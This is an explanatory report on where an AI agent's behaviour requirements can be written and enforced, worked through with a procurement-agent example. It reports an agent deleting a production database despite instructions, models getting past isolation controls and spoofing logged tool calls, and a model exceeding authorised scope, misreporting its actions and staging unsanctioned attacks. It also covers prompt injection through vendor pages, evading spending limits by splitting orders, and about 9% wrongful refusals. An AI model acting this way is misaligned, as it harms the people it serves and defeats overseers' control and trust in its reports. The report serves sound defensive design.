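# Where to specify an AI agent's behaviour requirements: prompts, tool schemas, orchestration code, configuration or a separate document

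## What a behaviour requirement is and where it can be written

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools and changes things outside the conversation. For example, an agent with access to a purchasing system can order office chairs, while a chatbot can only recommend them. The model itself only takes in and produces text, so other software has to turn its output into actions, keep track of what has happened and return the results. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) calls this surrounding software the harness. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, treats the model, programs, configuration and tool interfaces as one software system, whose behaviour comes from all of them together.

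A behaviour requirement is a statement of what an agent must do, must not do, or must hand over to a person, made on behalf of whoever answers for the agent. It becomes a commitment once an organisation has accepted it and others can hold the organisation to it. Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that settles what a system should do and under what constraints. For most software, that meant describing which output should follow from which input. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) argue that requirements for an agent must also state what it may do, to which resources, under whose authority, and when control returns to a human. They argue that current practice buries these decisions in prompts, tool schemas and runtime policies. Researchers have given requirements engineering for agents fairly little attention. Only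 26 of the 355 papers that Ge and colleagues reviewed contribute to it, the fewest for any of the five stages of development in the survey.

### A procurement agent

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, works through an example that is simple enough to follow and still awkward in the right places. A company runs an agent that searches the catalogues of approved vendors, retrieves contract data, compares quotes, drafts purchase orders and sends out requests for approval. Its rules include these:

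- Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders.
- Purchases above EUR 5,000 need human approval.
- Supplier ranking must be fair and contestable, so that someone who disagrees with a ranking can challenge it.

The threshold is illustrative. Koch notes that it depends on the organisation and that no ISO or NIST standard implies it.

Anyone with the list of vendors can check the first rule. The second is less precise than it looks because it needs a definition of "purchase". Two orders of EUR 3,000 for the same chairs on the same afternoon might count as one purchase or two. The third depends on what is fair, and people who know all the facts can still disagree about that.

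### The path of one tool call

Suppose an employee asks the agent for forty chairs, and the best quote comes to EUR 7,200.

Software first assembles the model's input. According to the agent toolkit documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, this input consists of the user's prompt, the system prompt, the tool definitions and the conversation so far. The system prompt is standing text that the operator, here the company that runs the agent, places before the conversation. It is the earliest artefact that can contain a requirement, such as "never order from a vendor who is not on the approved list". An instruction file, a text file of standing rules that the agent reads, can contain the same sentence. In both cases the model reads the rule as text, so Gertler and colleagues class such guidance as "model-visible context, not an enforced permission rule".

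The model now works out what to do next. Training has already shaped how it responds, partly through written norms with names such as "model specification" or "constitution" (Baracaldo, 2026, *From Alignment to Access Control*). An operator usually cannot edit that training, so a company's own EUR 5,000 rule is unlikely to be there.

The model outputs a proposed call, which names a tool, such as "create purchase order", and supplies arguments, such as a vendor number and an amount. This does not yet place an order. OpenAI likewise says that its models return a tool call and the application then executes code with the input from that call. A check outside the model can stop a bad order only if it runs after the model proposes the call and before the order takes effect.

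One such check, on the form of a call, uses the tool schema, a machine-readable description of a tool's name, purpose and permitted arguments. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a common standard for connecting models to outside software, a tool definition contains a unique name, a description in ordinary language, an input schema for the expected parameters and some optional fields. A developer can use the schema to require that every order include a vendor number, that the amount be a number and that values stay within set bounds. OpenAI offers a strict setting that makes the model's arguments adhere to the schema, provided the schema uses only a supported subset of the schema language. A well-formed call can still break a rule, for example if the vendor number belongs to a company that nobody has approved.

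The call also passes through the orchestration code, the program around the model that runs the loop, orders the steps and dispatches tool calls. A developer can write in this code that the agent must collect three quotes before it drafts an order, or that the loop stops after a certain number of turns. Anthropic's toolkit has settings for the number of turns and for spending, though the spending cap applies to the cost of running the model, not the price of the chairs. The toolkit also accepts hooks, which are functions that the application runs at fixed points in the loop. Hooks are outside the text that the model receives and can block a call before it executes.

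The permission check then decides whether this agent may make this call now. Its rules are often in configuration, meaning settings outside the program code, such as permissions, limits and credentials. Anthropic documents a fixed order for the check in its toolkit: hooks, rules that deny, rules that ask for confirmation, the session's general permission mode, rules that allow, and finally a callback to the application, which can ask a person. A matching deny rule blocks the call even if a hook has allowed it, and even in the mode that otherwise approves nearly everything. For the chairs, a company could have a hook or the callback compare the amount with EUR 5,000 and ask a manager. If the manager refuses, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Under a spending limit,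 a different approach could be to place two smaller orders, so the definition of "purchase" matters.

If the call isn't blocked, the tool's own software executes it with the credentials the operator has configured. The receiving system can also enforce requirements. For example, a purchasing system may refuse an order to an unknown vendor, whether a person or an agent sent it. The Model Context Protocol requires servers that offer tools to validate all inputs, implement access controls and limit the rate of calls, so the server can also check the arguments at this stage. The number and order of these steps vary by product.

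Finally, the software writes a log. As the loop runs, Anthropic's toolkit emits messages containing the model's requests and the tools' results, and it ends with a record of the cost and session number. Another of Koch's rules applies here, that someone must be able to attribute and replay every action that changes something. That requirement can go in the settings that determine what the software records and how long it keeps the record.

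A rule can be written at many places along the path, and real agents use several at once. Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components and illustrate them with a web research agent. Its instructions tell it to prefer primary sources, its sandbox (a technical boundary around what it can reach) confines it to certain domains, and its permission rules require the user's approval before it submits a form. Their evidence comes from coding agents, and they call the extension to other kinds of work a hypothesis. A procurement agent might need somewhat different components, but it would still need a path from a proposed order to an executed one.

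### Statement, enforcement and evidence

Someone who asks "where is the vendor rule?" may want to know where the company has stated it, where it is enforced, or where to find evidence that the agent followed it. People often treat these as one question, but they can have different answers.

Koch writes out the vendor rule in a form that helps to separate its statement, enforcement and evidence. The actor is the procurement agent. The action is to create a purchase order against a vendor record, on the condition that the vendor is on the approved list. The decision is to allow or deny, the evidence is a signed trace of that decision, and the procurement function owns the rule. In a typical company, the statement might sit in the purchasing rules, which the procurement department edits. Engineers might maintain the few lines of code that enforce the rule by comparing a vendor number with a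 list. The signed trace might go to a log store that a third group looks after.

Suppose procurement suspends a vendor on Monday, but the list used by the check isn't updated until Thursday. An order to that vendor on Tuesday passes. The log correctly shows that the check ran and allowed the order, so an auditor who reads only the log finds nothing wrong. To see the breach, the auditor also needs the dated statement. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) builds a method on comparing a written contract of what should have happened with an execution trace of what did. Operators can then diagnose a fault without having to remember how the agent was built. Song's scheme enforces authority outside the model.

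The more familiar failure is a requirement that is stated but not enforced. Baracaldo gives the example of a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. The system lacked an access control that would have blocked the deletion regardless of what the model proposed. Baracaldo accepts describing desired behaviour in a prompt to guide the model, and objects only when people treat the description as enforcement.

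Security engineers have long separated rules from the code that enforces them. In the access-control design that Baracaldo recommends, one component stores the rules, another uses them to decide whether an action is allowed, and a third intercepts the action and enforces the decision. An administrator can then change a rule without changing the application.

A program can also enforce a requirement that is not stated anywhere. If a developer types 5000 into a check, the check may work, but only the developer would know whether the figure includes tax. A monitor could report full compliance with such a rule even if nobody responsible had agreed to it. Ge and colleagues draw a related distinction between deriving a requirement and enforcing one that somebody has already supplied. In the safety and authority studies they compare, the detailed mechanisms are mostly for enforcement.

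A log used as evidence may not match what the software executed. Gertler and colleagues cite an independent investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models got past isolation controls during cybersecurity evaluations. Agents in the incident had circulated techniques for spoofing tool calls, so that the recorded commands differed from the executed ones. The investigators found spoofing, all of it small in scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Storing the log where the agent cannot write to it helps against later tampering, but does not establish that the entries were accurate when they were recorded.

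### Why "policy" misleads

Much of the writing on this subject calls all of these things "policy", and Baracaldo shows how much confusion this causes. Security staff use the word for access rules, often written in a formal language, which software evaluates before anyone can use a resource. Application developers use it for business rules and constraints on the flow of a program, such as an account's minimum balance. AI researchers often mean softer behavioural norms, for example that a model should not flatter its users, and even the definition of compliance with these is imprecise. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, the policy is the learned behaviour itself, or the model that has learned it. Four people could therefore agree that the procurement agent "follows policy" and each mean something different. "Behaviour requirement" avoids this because it refers only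 to the statement. The narrower term "runtime policy" is still useful, but only for a rule that software outside the model evaluates before an action goes ahead.

### Four tests for any place

A company could write the EUR 5,000 rule into a prompt, a schema, a program or a settings file, and each choice has drawbacks that may not be obvious at first. A check deep in the code may stop every large order without the head of procurement being able to see it. A sentence in a prompt is easy to read, but the agent may not follow it. We can compare these places using four tests.

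1. Does the agent keep the rule? For the approval rule somebody can count the large orders that went out without a signature, in ordinary use and also when a vendor's web page contains text written to mislead the model. The ranking rule allows no such simple count.

2. Can the people responsible find it? The head of procurement may not read code but has to be able to see the version now in force, and to learn whether other copies exist.

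3. Can they change it safely? Raising the limit to EUR 8,000 should take effect everywhere and leave the vendor rule as it was. In Song's account, a prompt edit that fixes one case routinely breaks another, and most changes to an agent's behaviour start outside the team that owns it, as when a provider retires a version of the model. A rule therefore also has to survive changes that its owners did not make.

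4. Can they prove it? Koch asks whether a third party could later determine which rule fired, whether the check really ran, and which human or service owned the decision. For the forty chairs, an auditor would want to find the manager's approval, the time of it, and the limit that applied on that day.

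## Requirements written in prompts and instruction files

A language model receives the system prompt, the instruction file, the employee's request and the text of a vendor's web page as one long stretch of text, with no separate memory for rules. It uses that text to compute how likely each possible continuation is. A sentence about spending limits has an effect because training on instructions has made continuations that respect such sentences more likely. This is usually enough, but nothing in the process checks the finished output against the sentence.

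Providers can train a model to prioritise some parts of this text, usually the system prompt over user messages and user messages over tool output. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, cites an experiment that found such rankings unreliable. The models gave more weight to claims of authority or expertise than to the formal markers of priority. A purchasing agent with this weakness could act on a message from someone who merely claims to be the finance director.

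### The approval rule as a sentence

The simplest version of the approval rule would be:

> Ask a manager for approval before you place any purchase above EUR 5,000.

This is clear for forty chairs at EUR 7,200. It is less clear whether the figure includes tax and delivery, or which exchange rate applies to a quote in dollars. "A manager" could be any manager, including the one requesting the chairs, and an employee's message that "my boss is fine with it" may or may not count as approval. The sentence also doesn't define "purchase" or cover what happens when the manager is on holiday. Someone in the procurement department would fill most of these gaps from habit or ask a colleague. The model fills them from its training and whatever else is in the context, and may fill them differently from one run to the next.

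A more careful author might write:

> Before you create a purchase order, add up everything ordered for the same request in the past thirty days, including tax and delivery. If the total is above EUR 5,000, send an approval request to the cost-centre manager. Do not create the order until the approval system shows that manager's approval. A message from the requester does not count as approval. If the manager has not answered after two working days, report the order as pending and stop.

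This closes several gaps. It still doesn't mention dollars, and the agent can add up a month of orders only if a tool returns them. One sentence has also become five, and two of them begin with "if", which may make the rule less effective.

### How much the wording matters

AGENTS.md is an open convention for instruction files. More than 60,000 open-source projects had adopted it by December 2025, according to *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts* (Zietsman, 2026). In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to instruction files from real projects. The rule required the agent to put a fixed marker comment directly below the first line of any Python function it added or changed.

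The experiment tested four wordings of the rule: a direct order, the same order with a reason, a sentence beginning "If you add or modify", and a sentence beginning "Never". Each version went at the end of the file. The experiment covered 86 tasks from 10 repositories, with three runs for each version. Two Claude models ran in Anthropic's coding tool, and two open-weight models ran in another tool, qwen-code. A session counted as compliant only if every function the agent had touched carried the marker. The table gives the compliance rates in per cent.

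| Model | Direct order | Order with a reason | "If you ..." | "Never ..." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 17.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

For the first three models, the "if" version did significantly worse than both the direct order and the order with a reason. The direct order covers exactly the same functions, so the logic of the rule can't explain the difference. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a conditional sentence makes the agent judge first whether its own action meets the condition. The procurement department could use a direct order just as easily, by writing "Get approval for every purchase above EUR 5,000" instead of "If a purchase is above EUR 5,000, get approval". The gain might not carry over, because Tsuchida and colleagues used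 only one sentence per style, and part of the gap may be due to those particular sentences.

The choice of model mattered more than the wording. In the same tool, the "Never" version worked in about 71% of cases with Opus 5 and 17% with Sonnet 5, which is from the same provider. A company that tuned its prompt on one model and then moved to a cheaper one could lose most of a rule's effect, even with the same prompt. The very low rates for the open-weight models are harder to interpret because Tsuchida and colleagues ran them only in qwen-code, so they cannot tell whether the model or the tool is responsible.

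It is unclear how closely a marker comment resembles a spending limit. A missing comment harms nobody, and a model may well follow a rule about money more reliably. But adding a comment never stops the agent from finishing its task, whereas asking for approval does. Tsuchida and colleagues cite a relevant evaluation of open-source contribution rules. All four models had 0% compliance with rules that required rejecting a contribution, even when the prompt included the exact text of the rule.

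### Hostile requests

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested rules much closer to those of a procurement agent. Its dataset, PolicyGym, covers ten families of rules, including limits on amounts, dual approval and bans on backdating. One example rule caps transfers at USD 500. In every test case that broke a rule, the agent had permission to use the tool, and the violation lay in the amount, the record or the circumstances.

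To build each test case, Shang and colleagues' software chose a tool in a simulated business system and filled in a rule for it. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote a request that would lead an agent either to break the rule or to stay within it. An agent that had not seen the rule proposed a call, and the software ran it and recorded the result. Another model and an ordinary rule-checking program both judged whether the call broke the rule, and people reviewed those judgements. The team then compared Claude Sonnet 5 with and without the policy text in its prompt.

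Without the rule text, the agent executed at least one violating call in 98.5% of 535 threat episodes, and in 99.3% of another 152 from scenario groups not used to generate training data. These figures are less dramatic than they sound because the test set kept only threat cases in which an agent without the rule had already made the forbidden call. An agent also can't reasonably be expected to respect a USD 500 limit that nobody has mentioned.

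With the policy text, violations fell to 14.8% (about 79 of the 535 episodes) and 13.2% (about 20 of the 152). The agent also refused about 9% of legitimate requests, which it never did without the text. For the procurement agent, a violation would be sending out an oversized order unsigned, and a wrongful refusal would be declining to buy EUR 900 worth of printer paper. The violation rates come from requests that a model wrote specifically to cause violations, so they don't predict what share of an office's ordinary purchases would go wrong.

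Shang and colleagues also tried a guard, a second model that reads the policy and judges each proposed call before it executes. Three general-purpose or decision models used as guards let through between 10.5% and 16.6% of attacks, hardly better than the agent on its own. After ten rounds of training on generated cases, a guard based on Qwen3-14B let through about 8% and blocked between 6% and 7.5% of legitimate episodes. Such a guard makes fewer mistakes, but it still reads the rule as text, as the agent does. The experiment did not compare guards with complete rule-checking programs, which Shang and colleagues say a company can use directly where it has them. Every violation in the dataset was also visible in a single call, so the experiment did not test violations that span several calls, such as an employee splitting a EUR 6,000 purchase into two orders.

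### Many rules at once

A real prompt contains many requirements. If an agent meets each of *n* requirements with probability *p*, and failures are independent, it meets all of them with probability *pⁿ*. With ten requirements at 85% each, the agent would meet all ten in about 20% of runs (0.85¹⁰).

Independence is a strong assumption here. If the failures always coincided, the agent would keep all ten rules in 85% of runs. But the failures could also be spread so that every run broke at least one rule, since ten rules that each fail in 15% of runs produce an average of 1.5 failures per run. The same per-rule figure is therefore compatible with the agent keeping the full set in anywhere from 0% to 85% of runs.

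The figure of roughly 85% comes from *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested eight models, mostly from late 2025, on 217 coding tasks with instructions spread over system prompts, user requests, project files, tool schemas and stored memory. Each task had about 33 yes-or-no checks on average, and three language models judged the recordings. The models passed between 79.75% and 85.64% of the checks but passed every check in only 9.66% to 28.11% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on both measures. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed every check in about 0.6% of tasks instead of 28%, so failures evidently cluster in some tasks. This may be partly because some tasks are harder or have fewer checks that apply.

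Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, got a different result. She gave 15 models short writing tasks with one to twelve rules, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and used a program to check every rule. For a given model and number of rules, breaking one rule was almost independent of breaking another, with a mean correlation of 0.067. With eight rules, the models kept each one about 41% of the time on average and all eight 5.7% of the time. If every model had kept each rule 41% of the time, independently of the others, they would have kept all eight less than 0.1% of the time. But the average mixes strong models with weak ones, and the strong ones probably account for most of the complete successes.

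The two results can both be right. In a short essay, little can go wrong that would break several rules at once. An agent that works for an hour can misread its task at the beginning, lose track of an instruction file, or accept a false instruction from a web page, and then break several rules as a result. If the procurement agent fails this way, it will keep all ten rules in more than 20% of runs, but its bad runs will be worse, because a run that skips the approval may also order from an unapproved vendor.

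In Vasileva's tests, as more rules were added, compliance fell fastest for rules that required the model to keep track of something throughout its output, and hardly fell for simple yes-or-no decisions. Comparing one price with EUR 5,000 seems closer to a yes-or-no decision, while adding up thirty days of orders, as the longer version of the approval rule requires, is closer to keeping track. Asking the models to plan first made no difference, and letting them correct themselves or try five times allowed them to follow only one or two more rules.

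### A deleted database and newer models

In July 2025, the coding agent of Replit, a company that sells AI tools for building software, deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing. Unlike the EUR 5,000 sentence, the instruction had no threshold to interpret and no approval to recognise, so better wording probably would not have helped much. Baracaldo calls relying on a request to the model in this way "Pretty Please" enforcement.

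One incident doesn't establish how often agents ignore such instructions, but it does show that the harm from each failure matters as well as the rate. A team can tolerate a missing marker comment in every fifth session because it can repair the omission afterwards, but it can't tolerate losing even one database a year.

Newer models follow more rules at once. Across all of Vasileva's tests, Claude 4.5 Sonnet satisfied every rule in 17.3% of prompts, Claude 4.6 Opus in 31.6% and Claude 4.7 Opus in 49.6%. OpenAI's models improved from 18.8% with GPT-5.2 to 64.2% with GPT-5.5, though GPT-5.5 satisfied every rule in fewer than half of prompts when there were seven rules. The problem may fade as models improve.

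The 2026 record on limits to what an agent may do is less encouraging. In September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had also become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping short. These two tendencies are hard to separate, because the persistence that helps an agent when a website times out can also lead it to go ahead before a manager has answered.

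Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* summarises tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in simulated cybersecurity exercises. The model carried out an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes continued after being told explicitly that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In some runs it wrote in its reasoning that an action was out of scope, then justified the action as harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation may have affected its behaviour. The results also may not apply to tasks very different from hacking, such as an office purchase.

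Still, the result matters to anyone who drafts prompts. Adding more prohibitions will always leave some actions "not explicitly forbidden", because no list can cover everything. The usual remedy in security is to forbid everything that isn't explicitly allowed. The testers had written that rule down, but the model sometimes ignored it.

### Changing one sentence in a long prompt

Programmers divide software into parts so that they can change one without affecting the others. A prompt can have headings, but the model reads the whole prompt together, and any sentence can affect how it responds to any other. With 30 rules, there are 435 pairs that could conflict. Suppose the procurement agent has been slow with urgent requests, and someone adds "Complete urgent orders on the same day". The agent now has one instruction to wait for the manager and another to finish that day, and the person who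 added the second may never have read the first.

Conflicts like this are common in professionally maintained prompts. *Arbiter* (2026) analyses the system prompts of three major coding agents by breaking each prompt into blocks and checking pairs of blocks for interference. The prompts run from 245 to 1,490 lines, and the analysis found 21 hand-labelled interference patterns. In the paper's example, one section requires the agent always to use its to-do list tool and another forbids it. The model resolves the contradiction without reporting it, and may resolve it differently from one run to the next. *Arbiter* argues that this makes the agent a poor choice for detecting such contradictions. Dividing a prompt into modules did not remove conflicts, which then tended to appear where the modules met.

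It is harder to establish whether one fix often breaks another rule. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (Breaux and Singhal, 2026) reviews some research consistent with Song's claim that this happens routinely. Models are highly sensitive to changes in their context, small changes to a tool's description can affect which tool they choose, and they lose information in the middle of long inputs. One study in the review found that unnecessary requirements in instruction files made agents less successful at their tasks.

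Some evidence points the other way. According to a summary by Tsuchida and colleagues, McMillan varied an instruction file's length, its structure, the position of the rule and the presence of a conflicting rule, and none of these changed the compliance rate. Vasileva found that a rule's position in the prompt had almost no effect. But McMillan also used the marker comment, which may be too simple a rule to reveal much interference. None of these experiments tested the claim directly by editing one rule in a working prompt and then counting failures of the others. The claim rests mostly on the experience of people who maintain prompts, which deserves some weight, but less than a measurement would.

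A team has to test the whole prompt after each change because it can't tell from the text which rules the change will affect. Breaux and Singhal report that people debug a prompt by revising it to locate the fault. Yu and Zhao (2026), in *4D-ARE*, call the general situation a "promptware crisis", in which development becomes trial and error and much of the knowledge stays in developers' heads. Their evidence is a pilot at a bank, and they describe their observations as preliminary.

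### What instruction files leave out

A prompt may also fail to state a requirement completely in the first place. Zietsman scored 34 public AGENTS.md files on five questions:

- Does the file define what finished work looks like?
- Does it give criteria for judging quality?
- Does it say what is outside the agent's task, and what to do at the boundary?
- Does it say how to treat different kinds of data?
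- Does it require verification before anyone accepts the output?

Each answer earned 0, 0.5 or 1 point. Three AI models scored every file independently, and 38 of the 102 scores (37%) fell below 2.5 out of 5. The files were weakest on how to treat different kinds of data. They often specified what the agent should do, but not what it must not do or what should happen in a borderline case. The short version of the EUR 5,000 rule has the same fault because it omits what the agent should do if nobody replies.

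The 37% figure depends heavily on which model scores the files and where the cutoff for an incomplete file is set. Claude scored half of the files below the cutoff, while Gemini scored 15% below it. Zietsman's method sets the cutoff at 3.0, but the results use 2.5. Because the overall median is 2.5, a cutoff of 3.0 would put at least half of the scores below it. The highest-ranked file was Zietsman's own, which the paper discloses. The study did not test whether agents behave better with complete files. The method checks whether a part is present, not whether it is correct, so a file with a spending limit of EUR 50,000 instead of EUR 5,000 would receive the same score.

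The files also differed in where they kept the rules, a sturdier finding because it does not depend on scoring. Some contained the rules, some only pointed to another file, and some did a bit of both. One pointed to a file that did not exist. Software that reads only AGENTS.md would miss rules that a project keeps elsewhere, and a manager who opens that file might conclude that the project has none.

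### The case for prompts

Despite these problems, prompts can still be a reasonable place to write requirements. The head of procurement can read the approval sentence, notice that it doesn't mention tax, and correct it in a minute without waiting for a new software release. Few other places allow this. It also makes unauthorised edits easier, but most organisations would still rather have rules their managers can read.

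Prompts are also good for requirements that need judgement. A program cannot check whether a supplier ranking is "fair", because there is no agreed definition of the word. A prompt can tell the agent to rank suppliers on total price, delivery date and warranty, to explain each position, and not to favour a vendor merely because the company has used it before. Baracaldo strongly criticises the use of prompts as a substitute for access control, but accepts that language models make it possible to state fuzzy policies that nobody could previously enforce. She considers soft enforcement the best option currently available for some of these policies, such as preventing a model from flattering its users.

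In Yu and Zhao's pilot, a bank's agent could retrieve every figure about its regional teams. When a manager asked why a region had reached only 80% of its target, the agent listed more figures, but she wanted causes and something to act on. Someone had to write down what a good explanation contains, because no permission setting could have fixed the problem. Yu and Zhao's method turns that description into text for the system prompt.

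A requirement that needs judgement is generally written as prose and given to a model, though the prompt is not the only place for it. Providers can train some of these requirements into the model, but most operators cannot edit that training. A separate guard can apply others, although a guard like the one in AgentPolicyForge also receives its policy as text.

Even a limit that software enforces is worth repeating in the prompt. An agent that has read the EUR 5,000 rule can ask the manager before it proposes the order, while an agent that hasn't will run into the block and may look for a way around it. The limit is then written in two places, and whoever raises it has to change both.

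## Requirements written in tool schemas

Software can enforce only the part of a tool schema that lists the arguments and their permitted values, by rejecting calls that don't match. The rest is prose about what the tool does and when to use it. The model reads this prose, but no program checks calls against it, so a rule in a tool description works the same way as a rule in a prompt.

### A schema for purchase orders

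For the procurement agent, a shortened schema could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "create_purchase_order",
  "description": "Creates a purchase order. Do not split one purchase into several orders.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "vendor_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["V-104", "V-221", "V-387"]
      },
      "amount_eur": {
        "type": "number",
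        "maximum": 5000,
        "description": "Total including tax and delivery."
      }
    },
    "required": ["vendor_id", "amount_eur"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The keyword `enum` lists every accepted value, and `maximum` sets the upper limit. A separate tool, `request_purchase_approval`, takes a vendor and an amount with no maximum. It sends the request to the cost-centre manager but doesn't create an order. If the manager approves, the purchasing system places the order itself.

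As long as software enforces this schema, the agent can't use `create_purchase_order` to buy the forty chairs for EUR 7,200, or to buy anything from a vendor outside the list. This holds whichever model the company uses and whatever instructions a vendor's web page contains.

Two rules in the example are still written only in prose: the amount must include tax and delivery, and the agent must not split a purchase. If the model enters EUR 4,500, the check passes even though 19% tax brings the price to EUR 5,355. The server, the program that offers the tool and carries out the calls, could prevent this by calculating the total from the catalogue instead of accepting the model's figure.

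Some companies might prefer to let the agent place a large order itself once it has an approval number. A schema can require the number, but it can't check whether the model invented it, so the server has to look it up.

### What a schema leaves out

A schema describes one call, so two orders of EUR 3,600 for the same chairs both satisfy it. The server can't use a session to link the two orders, because the July 2026 revision of the protocol removed sessions, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A server that needs to connect several calls has to issue an identifier, such as a basket number, which the model passes back each time. The server could then add up everything in a basket, but the agent could open a second basket and start again from zero. To catch that, the server needs code that looks up past orders, which moves the rule out of the schema and into a program.

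The schema also doesn't record where the limit came from. An engineer who finds `"maximum": 5000` can't tell whether it is a procurement decision, a technical limit of the purchasing system or a value somebody typed in for a test. JSON doesn't allow comments. The protocol has a `_meta` field for an organisation's own data, which a company could use to record an owner and a date. Standard client software ignores entries it doesn't recognise, so the record would help only people and programs that know to look for it.

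### Leaving out the tool

The strongest way to use a schema is to leave out the tool that would permit the forbidden act, so that the model has no threshold or exception to interpret. An agent without a tool for adding vendors can't put a company on the approved list and then order from it. A stricter employer could offer only `draft_purchase_order` and have a person send every order, but then even an order for EUR 900 worth of printer paper would have to wait. The model may still propose a call to a tool that doesn't exist, but the server has nothing to run and returns an error.

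The Model Context Protocol specification lets a server show different tools to different callers, depending on their credentials. The procurement agent could therefore receive a shorter list than a human buyer. The server also has to reject calls to the hidden tools, because a caller may know their names from elsewhere.

Leaving out a tool doesn't prevent an action if another tool can produce the same result. An agent with a general web browser might still place an order on the purchasing site if it can get a password. A command line gives an agent even more ways to work around the omission. Anyone who leaves out a tool therefore has to review all the remaining tools together.

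A missing tool is also hard to notice. The head of procurement can read a limit of 5,000 in the schema, but nothing there shows that somebody left out `add_vendor` on purpose. An engineer may add it a year later because users keep asking for it, so the decision to omit it needs a written record outside the schema.

### Where the check has to run

Software can apply a schema while the model is writing the call, when the call reaches the server, or at both points. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that applies it during writing. The model produces its output in small pieces, and at each step the software excludes any piece that would break the schema, so the result always has the right form. But the setting controls only calls the model produces under it, so a script, another application or an agent with the setting off can still send the server an order for EUR 7,200.

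The setting also doesn't cover every kind of limit. Amazon's AWS documentation lists `enum` among the features its structured outputs support, and `minimum` and `maximum` among those they don't. The format could therefore enforce the vendor list but not the EUR 5,000 limit. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, most of the company's programming helpers remove an unsupported limit from the schema and write it into the field's description. A limit that software could have checked becomes a note to the model, although nobody has edited the rule. Some helpers check the result against the original schema afterwards. The Java helper rejects the unsupported limit at the outset, which is safer because the developer notices. Anthropic documents this conversion for structured answers rather than tool calls, but its strict tool setting has the same schema restrictions.

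Providers differ in whether they accept `minimum` and `maximum`. A comparison by dottxt, which sells competing software, lists OpenAI and Google's Gemini as accepting them. If that is right, a company could lose a check on the amount by switching providers, even if its schema stays the same.

The limit is enforced only if the tool's server checks it. The protocol requires servers to make such checks but includes no test of whether they do. A server's check applies to every caller and can use the current vendor list. The `enum` list in the schema is a copy that a client may keep after fetching it, so it may be out of date. In the specification's example, the client may keep the list of tools for five minutes.

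According to the specification, servers should report out-of-range values and breaches of business rules in a form that lets the model correct the call and try again. This works well for a date in the wrong format, but when a call exceeds a spending limit, the easiest "correction" is to enter a smaller amount. The error message should therefore direct the agent to `request_purchase_approval`, and the server should calculate the price itself.

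The company can't count on the client application to stop a bad call before then. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) shows code from NextChat, a chat application, that logs the model's request and passes it straight to the tool without asking anyone to approve it.

### What "read-only" and "destructive" promise

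Servers can also attach annotations to their tools, short labels that describe how a tool behaves. A March post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) lists the four that concern behaviour, with the default value of each.

| Annotation | Question it answers | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Could its changes destroy something, as opposed to only adding to it? | Yes |
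| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties or content? | Yes |

The defaults are worst-case values, although the post notes that client applications vary in how strictly they apply them. A typical application might run read-only tools automatically and show a warning before destructive ones.

The specification requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* adds that even their descriptive parts are not guaranteed to be accurate. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. When annotations were first under discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it can't trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client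 decide how much weight to give it. In practice, according to the post, most clients trust a server because someone installed it.

Even accurate labels work poorly for purchasing. An order adds a record and deletes nothing, and the post advises server authors to mark additive operations as not destructive. A client that asks for confirmation only before destructive calls would therefore let an order for EUR 4,900 go through without confirmation.

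Labels also describe each tool separately, but some dangers come from combining tools. The post uses Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send messages out. An attacker who controls some of that content may get the agent to send out the data. The procurement agent does all three, because it reads contracts, looks at vendors' pages and contacts people, so the danger would remain even if every tool had an accurate label.

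The post says that annotations "aren't enforcement" and recommends network controls or a sandbox for anything that needs a guarantee. Software outside the model can still use annotations as one input when it evaluates a rule. The annotations may also change, since an interest group within the project counts six open proposals to revise them.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

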